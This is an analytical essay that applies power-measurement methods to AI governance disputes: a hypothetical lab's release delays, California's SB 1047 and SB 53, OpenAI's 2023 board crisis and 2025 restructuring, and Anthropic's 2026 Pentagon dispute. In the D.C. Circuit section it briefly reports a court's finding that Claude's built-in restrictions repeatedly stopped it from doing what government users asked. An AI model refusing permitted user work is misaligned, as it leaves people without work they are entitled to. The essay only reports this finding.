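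Dahl thought the results roughly fitted what people already knew about the Senate, and some evidence supports him. Of the six senators who had sat on the Foreign Relations Committee for at least five years, four were in the top third on foreign policy. Of the six who had sat that long on the Finance Committee, five were in the top third on taxes. Committee members may have persuaded their colleagues or rewritten bills until the Senate was willing to pass them, but roll-call votes can't show which.

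Domhoff says that Dahl's probability equations never proved useful, but later researchers have used a similar subtraction on a larger scale. Slate (2014) reports that Martin Gilens compared American opinion surveys from the 1960s to the early 2000s with what the federal government did. He found that a policy had a one in five chance of passing when 20% of the richest tenth of Americans favoured it and just under a one in two chance when 80% did, a difference of a little under 0.3.

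Other people who wanted the same things as the rich may account for part of that difference. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page addressed this by including economic elites, interest groups and average citizens in one statistical model of 1,779 policy issues. The model estimates how much each group's preferences matter when the other groups' preferences stay the same, which was also the purpose of comparing senators in pairs.

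### A procedure for a frontier lab

No frontier lab has made 1,779 comparable decisions about releasing models. An outsider might find ten or twenty, with incomplete records of who wanted what. The outsider can apply the same method to these decisions in five steps.

1. Fix the scope, such as "proposals to delay a release because of disputed safety tests", and the direction, which tells us what it means to be in favour. Dahl noted that researchers could define the direction by whether a bill passes, by the president's position, or by the bill's content. Here, being in favour should always mean wanting the delay, so a supporter of a motion to cancel one counts as opposed.

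2. List the decisions before finding out how they ended. The list should come from a rule that picks up dull cases as well as dramatic ones. For example, the list could include every safety review that OpenAI carries out before internal use or public release. News reports are a poor source, because reporters tend to hear about a dispute when the loser resigns.

3. Record each actor's position, with a date, from evidence that predates the decision. Minutes, memos, published letters and emails disclosed in court are all suitable. If there is no such evidence, leave the position blank instead of guessing it from the outcome. Dahl thought that if we knew when each of the top Soviet leaders had revealed his position on various issues, we could deduce a great deal about who was running the country.

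4. Write down what will count as each outcome, then code the decisions. "The lab delayed the release" is too vague. "The lab released the model at least 30 days after the planned date" is better, although it would also count a delay caused by a broken data centre. It helps to have two people code the outcomes separately, without knowing the actors' positions.

5. Calculate how often each actor prevailed, the difference in probabilities, and the result for each pair of actors who disagreed. Publish the number of decisions next to every score.

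A simple tally gives every decision the same weight. In New Haven, an eye-testing programme and a proposal to spend more on libraries each counted as one school decision. At a lab, a week's delay to a minor update shouldn't count as much as a six-month delay to the company's most capable model. Researchers can score major and minor decisions separately, or they can weight decisions by importance, but they should choose the weights before seeing who won.

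### Ten proposals to delay a release

Suppose that over two years Larkspur, the invented lab, considers ten proposals to delay a release and adopts four. Actor A is the head of safety, Actor B is a director, and Actor C is an investor who opposes every delay.

| Proposal | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | For | Against | Adopted |
| 2 | For | For | Against | Adopted |
| 3 | For | Against | Against | Adopted |
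| 4 | For | Against | Against | Rejected |
| 5 | For | Against | Against | Rejected |
| 6 | For | Against | Against | Rejected |
| 7 | Against | For | Against | Adopted |
| 8 | Against | For | Against | Rejected |
| 9 | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |
| 10 | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |

Larkspur adopts three of the six proposals A backs and one of the four A opposes. A therefore prevails in 3 + 3 = 6 of the ten decisions. The chance of a delay is 3/6 when A backs it and 1/4 when A opposes it, a difference of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

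| Actor | Adopted when in favour | Adopted when opposed | Prevailed | Difference in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 10 | 0.25 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 8 of 10 | 0.58 |
| C | No cases | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Cannot be calculated |

C prevails as often as A, but we can't calculate a difference for C because C opposed all ten proposed delays. Larkspur rejected six of them, so anyone who opposed all ten would have prevailed six times, even with no influence. C may be powerless, or Larkspur might have adopted eight of the delays if C hadn't objected. To find out, we would need some decisions on which C supported a delay or kept quiet.

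This problem is common, because most proposals fail in most institutions. In Gilens's data, policies that 80% of the rich supported still failed slightly more often than they passed. An actor who usually prefers the status quo will often prevail without doing anything, while one who wants change will look weaker than it is. At a lab that releases most of its models on schedule, the people who favour release have this advantage.

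A and B disagree on six proposed delays. Larkspur adopts one of the four that only A wants and one of the two that only B wants. B ranks higher because Larkspur adopts 1/2 of the delays only B wants, compared with 1/4 for A. B also wins four of the six disagreements.

Ten decisions are too few to give much confidence in any of these scores. If Larkspur had rejected proposal 7, A's difference would have been 0.50 instead of 0.25. If it had adopted proposal 7 but rejected proposal 3, A's difference would have been only 0.08. Someone who picked six of the ten proposals at random would include at least three of the four adopted ones 45% of the time, so A's score is very weak evidence of influence. For B, who backed four proposals and saw three adopted, the corresponding figure is 12%. Even with forty decisions in the same proportions, random picks would do at least as well as A about one time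 in ten.

Ranking B above A is a reasonable guess and a good reason to look at proposals 3 to 8 in detail. One well-documented case in which the chief executive changed her mind after B's phone call would be stronger evidence of B's influence than the score.

### Partial wins

Many disputes end in compromise rather than a win or a loss. For these, researchers score preference attainment, which is how close the outcome is to what an actor wanted. They place the possible outcomes on a scale and mark the actor's ideal point, the status quo and the actual outcome. Then they compare the distance from the ideal point to the outcome with the distance from the ideal point to the status quo.

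Suppose Larkspur plans to release a model at once, its head of safety wants to wait six months, and the company waits two. The plan was six months away from her ideal and the result is four months away, so she has closed a third of the gap:

attainment = 1 − (distance from ideal to outcome) / (distance from ideal to status quo) = 1 − 4/6 = 0.33

In a tally of wins and losses, this would have to count as either a defeat, because she didn't get her six months, or a victory, because there was a delay.

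The formula doesn't work for an investor who was happy with the original plan, because his distance from the status quo is zero and we can't divide by zero. For him, it is better to report the change in distance, which is two months for the worse. This change is also safer for comparing actors, because an actor who asks for very little can close the whole gap by gaining very little.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

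California's attempts to regulate frontier AI show how much the scores can depend on the period we count. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to fit laws including SB 53.

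The labs stated their positions on SB 1047 in public letters. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the legislature, offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. Anthropic accepted mandatory safety plans and wanted developers to be liable for catastrophes they caused. It opposed creating a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and wanted to sharply restrict the state's power to sue companies before any harm occurred. In August the legislature replaced the office with a smaller board and narrowed the power to sue. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI wrote to Wiener opposing the bill and argued that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier AI.

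In the table, 1 means that an actor wanted a provision or that the provision became law, and 0 means the opposite. Wiener's positions come from the bill as he introduced it. OpenAI gets a 0 throughout because it didn't want the state to pass such a law.

| Provision | Wiener | Anthropic | OpenAI | Law after the veto | Law after SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety plan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
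| New liability for catastrophes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New state office for frontier models | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawsuits over poor precautions before any harm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last 0 is debatable. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published plan even if nobody gets hurt, but the law sets no general standard for how good the plan's precautions must be.

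An actor's closeness to an outcome is the share of the four provisions on which the law matches its position.

| Actor | After the veto | After SB 53 | Change | Average of both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | 0.00 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.88 |

A count that stopped in 2024 would show a complete win for OpenAI and a complete loss for Wiener. The veto left the law unchanged, so it was no closer to what any actor wanted, and no further away. SB 53 then moved the law closer to what Wiener and Anthropic wanted and further from what OpenAI wanted. By the end of 2025, the law was as close to Anthropic's position as to OpenAI's.

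The average in the last column counts the veto and the later signing as two separate, equally important contests. I would rather use the law that resulted, because both rounds concerned the same question and the second replaced the result of the first. But the average is partly justified, since the veto gave the labs another year without a state safety law.

Positions also changed between the rounds. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as meeting the state's requirements if they had signed up to the European Union's code of practice or agreed to work with a federal agency on safety. This is milder than opposing any state law. If we score it as 0.5 on the safety plan, OpenAI's closeness is 0.88 both before and after SB 53, and its loss disappears. Wiener's final score changes more, rising from 0.25 to 1 if we take his wishes from SB 53 instead of SB 1047. He may have changed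 his mind about what the law should contain, or asked for what he thought Newsom would sign. His gain from SB 53 is 0.25 either way, which is another reason to prefer changes in score over final scores.

These numbers don't show who caused the result. Anthropic got what it wanted on the state office and early lawsuits, but so did OpenAI, and so would anyone else who opposed them. The legislature's August 2024 amendments are better evidence that Anthropic had some influence, because they came after its letter and matched several of its requests, though other critics of the bill had made similar requests.

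Newsom isn't in the table, although his signature would have made SB 1047 law. He would also be hard to score. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, also applies to models based on the computing power used to train them, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Judging him by his stated objection would therefore give him a poor score on SB 53, even though he signed it.

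## Who held power when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night he had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving. No other fight inside a frontier lab has left so much evidence. Most of it comes from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left in 2018. He claimed that the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. Text messages, emails and sworn testimony came out in the case, much of it at a trial in spring 2026.

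The trial didn't settle whose account is right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The witnesses also had reasons to slant their accounts, since Altman and Microsoft were defendants and the former directors had their own conduct to defend. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, notes that the latest batch was a partial record selected to support Musk's claims.

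### Votes on the board

The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, did not work there.

The board had six directors, so a majority required four votes. The Shapley-Shubik index, which counts how often each member's vote completes a majority, gives every director 1/6. A second measure counts how often a director's vote is decisive. This happens when exactly three of the other five vote in favour, which is 10 of the 32 possible combinations of their votes, or 31%. Both measures give zero to the staff and to Microsoft because neither had a vote, although Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

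These figures assume that directors vote independently. If Altman and Brockman always vote together, the pair is decisive in 10 of the 16 combinations of the other directors' votes, and each of the other four directors is decisive in 4 of 16. All four had to agree to remove Altman against the pair's wishes.

In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until several directors had left and the majority was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. Each departure raised the index of every remaining director equally, including Altman's, so the index would not have shown the change in the majority that Sutskever was waiting for.

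### Five days in November

On Thursday, November 16, the four signed a document dismissing Altman. They relied partly on a 52-page memo in which Sutskever accused him of a consistent pattern of lying. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that much of the memo's material came from Murati, the chief technology officer. The directors chose Murati as interim chief executive and told her that night. McCauley later testified to "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

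Murati warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news at noon on Friday. In its public statement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman, whom the directors had removed from the board, quit within hours, and so did the head of research. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. McCauley heard that the two men were phoning staff to say there had been an "evil coup".

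By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion. Sutskever said in his deposition that over the weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, the other directors were more open to it, and it soon fell through because of practical obstacles.

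On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and announced that they still stood by their decision. That night Nadella said publicly that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. Early Monday morning, Murati texted Altman that a letter from the staff "wouldn't matter" because the directors didn't care if everyone quit.

More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft's subsidiary unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, reversing his position. He could have stopped the dismissal on Thursday by withholding his vote, but by Monday he could not undo it, because Altman and Brockman were off the board and three of the four remaining members still supported the dismissal.

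Tuesday's talks were about who would sit on the new board. Altman asked Microsoft's executives about candidates, and according to GeekWire, Scott replied "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud. The two sides settled on Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Altman, who texted Microsoft "It's bullshit but i want to save this", would return as chief executive without a board seat, and the new directors would oversee an investigation into his dismissal.

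| Actor | Index | Wanted | Threatened | Got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo | 1/6 each | Altman out | To let staff leave | An investigation; D'Angelo kept his seat |
| Sutskever | 1/6 | Altman out, then back | To leave, by signing the letter | Altman back, but lost his own seat |
| Altman and Brockman | 1/6 each | To return under a new board | To take the staff to Microsoft | Their jobs, but not their seats |
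| Staff | 0 | Altman back, the directors out | To resign | Nearly everything |
| Microsoft | 0 | No loss of staff to rivals | To hire them itself | A stable OpenAI and some say over the board |

The episode would count as a defeat for the board in a tally of wins and losses. The directors did better on the narrower question of who should supervise Altman, because he did not regain his board seat and vote until the investigation ended in March 2024.

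### What made the directors give way?

There are four competing explanations for Altman's return. The staff may have had the power all along. Microsoft's job offer may have given force to their threat to leave. The directors may have defeated themselves by handling the dismissal badly. Or Altman's personal following may have decided the outcome. All four predict that he would return, so we can't use his return to choose between them. Each depends on a different claim about what would have happened if circumstances had been different.

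Altman would very likely have stayed out if the staff had accepted his dismissal, as we would expect if they held the power. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati, who had supplied much of the case against Altman, also said she backed his return because she thought the company might fall apart. It is hard to see what other than staff opposition would have threatened the company so quickly.

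But a threat to wreck a company works only on people who want to save it. Fortune (2023) reports that a lawyer told Toner she would breach her legal duties if she stayed on the board and the company collapsed. Toner replied that even OpenAI's destruction might fit its mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. A director with that view might well have let everyone leave.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's angry employees mattered because, without it, they would have had no single employer ready to take them all. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She said it made the threat of a mass exit much more credible and gave Altman more leverage. The offer also made destroying OpenAI a poor way to serve its mission, since the same people could have gone on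 building the same technology inside Microsoft without a nonprofit board supervising them.

The timing fits Toner's account. The directors held out through Friday's resignations and the weekend's negotiations, then gave way within two days of Nadella's public offer. But the staff letter came out in those same two days, so timing alone can't separate the offer's effect from the letter's. Toner also has some reason to prefer an explanation in which a trillion-dollar company overwhelmed the board. According to People Matters, Nadella testified that he made the offer because employees were already planning to leave, and he denied demanding Altman's return. Even if both claims are true, the offer could have made leaving easier.

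Credit for Altman's return is hard to divide between the staff's threat and Microsoft's offer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that his chance of returning was 0.1 with neither, 0.1 with the offer alone, 0.5 with the threat alone and 0.9 with both. By Dahl's subtraction, the threat raised the chance by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, given the offer, and the offer raised it by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, given the threat. These add up to 1.2, but the threat and offer together raised the chance by only 0.8, because both figures include the 0.4 that required both. On these numbers the staff mattered more, but there is no single figure for Microsoft's share of the result.

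In the third explanation, the same directors make the same decision, but more competently. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the company's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, supports this. According to the summary, the board had acted within its discretion, but on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The board had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed, and blamed the directors' inexperience. He hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

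But some of the haste and secrecy had a purpose. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. If he was right, a slower and more open process would have failed earlier. The counterfactual is more convincing if it changes only what happened after the announcement, when the directors no longer needed secrecy and could have given their reasons. Nadella, who called the affair "amateur city", said he never got a specific explanation.

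Murati could also have told the staff that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Toner is right, one well-placed executive might have changed the result by speaking up. Still, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that the executives threatened to quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within 30 minutes. Executives that hostile to the board might not have listened to Murati either.

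The remaining explanation is employees' loyalty to Altman. To test whether it mattered, we would need to see the same board dismiss a less popular chief executive just as clumsily. The early resignations are the best evidence that it did, because the people who quit on Friday did so before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. The 750 signatures are weaker evidence. Murati and Sutskever both signed, though neither was a devoted follower. Many employees also held shares that would have lost much of their value if OpenAI had collapsed, and once most of the company had signed, it was probably harder to refuse than to sign.

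The most plausible account is that loyalty to Altman and the board's silence turned the staff against the dismissal, their threat to leave put the company at risk, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat believable. The staff's role is the best supported, because without their threat Microsoft would have had nobody to hire. The effect of the board's silence is the hardest to judge, because nobody knows how employees would have reacted to a full explanation.

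The text messages make Microsoft's influence over the new board easier to assess. Nadella objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and neither joined. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined in March 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Summers "too risky", but Summers joined anyway. Most of the other people Microsoft suggested never joined. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. The board could have done so, but Altman was negotiating the new board's membership and asked Microsoft whether it could "live with" the result. Microsoft had something close to a veto over some candidates, but not all.

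### What one win can tell us

Some commentators concluded within weeks that OpenAI's researchers had proved they had enormous influence over the company's direction. Others saw the same five days as a triumph for Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI. The day after the settlement, Meyer (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that the "coup plotters" were either out or severely chastened. A week later, in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*, he relayed a report that Microsoft and other investors would get no seats on the enlarged board.

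One win is weak evidence for either conclusion. Suppose we start by treating every win rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for OpenAI's staff in disputes like this. After one win, our best estimate of the rate is 67%, but the 95% interval runs from 16% to 99%. The true uncertainty is greater, because people study November 2023 precisely because the staff won so dramatically, while this calculation assumes the dispute was picked at random.

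The staff got the chief executive they wanted, but they didn't delay a release or change a safety policy. The directors' complaint wasn't about a particular model either. The WilmerHale summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

The employees' threat to leave worked under unusual conditions. Almost all of them wanted the same thing, another company was willing to hire them all at once, and OpenAI could not replace them. A dispute over safety would probably divide the staff. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded two teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on one of them, testified that she left because she saw no other role there where she could do that work, but her departure did not lead hundreds of colleagues to threaten to leave too.

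### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's next big fight over control lasted almost a year and involved a different set of actors. Since 2019, a nonprofit had controlled a business whose investors' returns were capped. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have kept shares and money for charity but lost almost all control over the company's operations.

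The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is incorporated and based, so they could obstruct the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The final terms, which took effect on October 28, set out the powers that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has over directors and releases. On safety and security, the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits. The attorneys general also secured regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and 21 days' notice of major changes to the Foundation's rights.

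This is fairly good evidence of influence, because we can compare a dated first proposal with the final terms. No such record exists for November 2023, when the actors' demands shifted by the hour. But the attorneys general weren't the only people pressing OpenAI. When it changed course in May, it credited conversations with civic leaders as well as with the two offices. Critics may have persuaded the officials or given them more leverage. The trial revealed little about this, because the judge barred most questions about the attorneys general, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

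Critics did not get everything they wanted. OpenAI abolished the limits on investors' returns, as SoftBank had demanded, and did not clearly separate the charity from the business. By May 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as Musk's paid expert, said that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. Musk's own challenge failed because he filed it too late, and Bloomberg Law reports that the case is heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

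Microsoft was in a much stronger formal position than in 2023. It still had no seat on the board, and one of its executives testified that it had "zero voting rights", but its 2019 investment gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. If the six-member board of 2023 had voted on a restructuring that also needed Microsoft's consent, Microsoft would have been decisive in 22 of the 64 combinations of the directors' votes, those with at least four in favour. Each director would have been decisive in 10 of the 64 combinations of the other directors' votes and Microsoft's decision. Microsoft's score of zero was correct for the decision to dismiss Altman, but it would greatly understate Microsoft's power over a restructuring.

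Microsoft used its position well and ended up with 27% of the company, slightly more than the Foundation's 26%, and no limit on its returns. Under the old terms, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence. An independent panel must now make that declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032 whether or not it does. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business, though OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

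Employees, who were to own about a quarter of the new company, did not threaten to quit en masse. Many stood to gain from a structure that attracted more investment, so they had little reason to repeat the threat that had worked in 2023. Some former employees publicly opposed the plan, but they could not pressure the company by threatening to resign.

Only part of the 2023 ranking therefore carries over to the restructuring. Microsoft ranks near the top in both disputes, because it could hire the staff in 2023 and could refuse its consent to the restructuring. The staff drop from first place to near the bottom, as far as outsiders can tell. Anyone who used the events of November 2023 to predict who would influence the restructuring would have left out SoftBank and both attorneys general.

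## Who prevailed when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Two state attorneys general got much of what they wanted from OpenAI in 2025. A few months later, Anthropic refused the federal government's terms, even though the government had far more to threaten it with. Each side has since won a court case, so each can claim victory.

### From contract to court

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the mostly undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It also picked Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI for similar work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand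 military use of AI*).

The military's usage policy for Claude was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. These restrictions were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

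In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded draft contracts from December until early March. Meanwhile, on January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

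Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

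The Pentagon issued the designation under two laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures challenged in her court in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also held that the 2010 law covers sabotage by an adversary, and that the government had no real evidence of such a threat.

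The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case and upheld the second designation 2–1 on September 25. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but read the 2018 law as applying regardless of the company's motives.

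Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, so the September result may not last.

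The two courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon would have done the same to a company that refused its terms quietly. The government could have defeated the free speech claim by showing that it would have. Lin found that it had not shown this. The Pentagon had raised no concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's statement. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, rather than over Anthropic's opinions. The Pentagon's treatment of a lab that had refused the same terms privately would be useful evidence, but there is no public record of such a lab.

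### Four decisions with different results

The dispute involved at least four decisions, and they ended differently.

| Decision | The administration wanted | Anthropic wanted | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms for Claude | All lawful uses | Two bans | Both bans remain |
| Military use of Claude | Claude without the bans | Claude with the bans | Little or no Claude |
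| Use of Claude in the rest of government | None | Continued use | A court has blocked the ban |
| Terms that rival labs accept | All lawful uses | Firm limits on both uses | Lawful use, with some disputed limits |

Anthropic prevailed in the sense that it has so far kept its position on the two uses. On the night of the ban, it declared that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change that position. But Anthropic had already offered to give up its other restrictions by the time Hegseth made his threats. The Pentagon therefore had some influence over what Anthropic was willing to sign, even though the offer never became a contract.

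The result on military use is less clear, because each side ended up with its second choice. The Pentagon most wanted Claude without the bans, but its actions suggest that it preferred going without Claude to accepting them. Anthropic most wanted the military to use Claude with the bans, but Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch suppliers, so he too preferred that outcome to dropping the bans.

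We can apply the preference attainment formula if we count places in these rankings as distances. The old arrangement was two places from the Pentagon's ideal and the new one is one place away, so the Pentagon closed half the gap. Anthropic started at its ideal and ended one place away. The Pentagon's ranking is uncertain, because some wording of the bans may have been acceptable to Michael. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and said "I think we are very close here."

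The Pentagon also took months to move away from Anthropic's models. It used them in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By September 10, it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, Michael told reporters, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Scoring this decision in April and again in October would therefore give different results.

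Anthropic clearly won on the government-wide ban. Lin blocked both the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with the company, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling covers only the Pentagon and work for it. In April, White House officials were already talking with Amodei about how to use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to compete for agencies' business, but agencies may still drop Claude for lawful reasons.

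Rival labs mostly gave the Pentagon the wording it wanted. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle and reports that the announcement described the tools as intended for "lawful operational use".

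The results of the first two decisions largely follow from who had authority over each. Anthropic writes its own terms, and the Pentagon chooses its own suppliers, a right that Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the company has never challenged. The government-wide ban is more informative because a judge overruled the president. Agencies had begun to comply within hours of his order, and some had already cut off Claude. Without Lin's ruling, the ban would very probably have stayed in force, so in Dahl's terms her M was close to 1.

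Adding up the four results would be a mistake, partly because the total depends on how outcomes are split. Counting the contractor boycott separately gives Anthropic another win. Counting each rival's contract separately could give the Pentagon eight. It makes sense to split an outcome where different people made the decisions or one part could have gone differently from the rest, and to report each result separately.

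### Harsanyi on the costs of power

Dahl's threat to fail Jones has the same M whether carrying it out would cost him an afternoon of paperwork or his job.

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to include such costs. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* (1962), he defined the cost of A's power over B as what A gives up to use it, and the strength of that power as what B would lose by refusing. These are opportunity costs, so they include forgone benefits as well as money spent. Baldwin notes that Dahl learned of Harsanyi's work too late to use it in *Who Governs?*, but praised it in an appendix as a promising and highly important addition. Baldwin complains that later writers on power neglected costs anyway.

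A simplified calculation shows how the strength of a threat might affect a lab. Let L be the loss from a penalty, q₁ the chance of suffering it after refusing, and q₂ the chance of suffering it after complying. The threat gives the lab a reason to comply worth

(q₁ − q₂) × L

and the lab should refuse if complying would cost it more than that. Suppose the penalty is $3 billion and its probability is 0.8 if the lab refuses and 0.1 if it complies. The threat is then worth 0.7 × $3 billion = $2.1 billion. If the government distrusts the lab so much that the penalty has a probability of 0.6 even after it complies, the same threat is worth only $0.6 billion.

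This second possibility came up in the San Francisco case. The government's lawyers said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the punishment just by accepting the terms on February 27. That was a legal argument made months later, and Hegseth's ultimatum had clearly offered a way out. Still, a government's threats are less likely to work if it argues that compliance makes no difference.

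The reported costs are easier to list than to compare. Several of the most important figures come from a party to the case.

| Cost | Reported size | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Pentagon agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | Undisputed in court |
| Anthropic's Pentagon-related revenue, if all the measures took effect | A fall of 50–100% | Anthropic (a party) |
| Anthropic's total 2026 revenue, if all the measures took effect | A fall of "multiple billions of dollars" | Anthropic (a party) |
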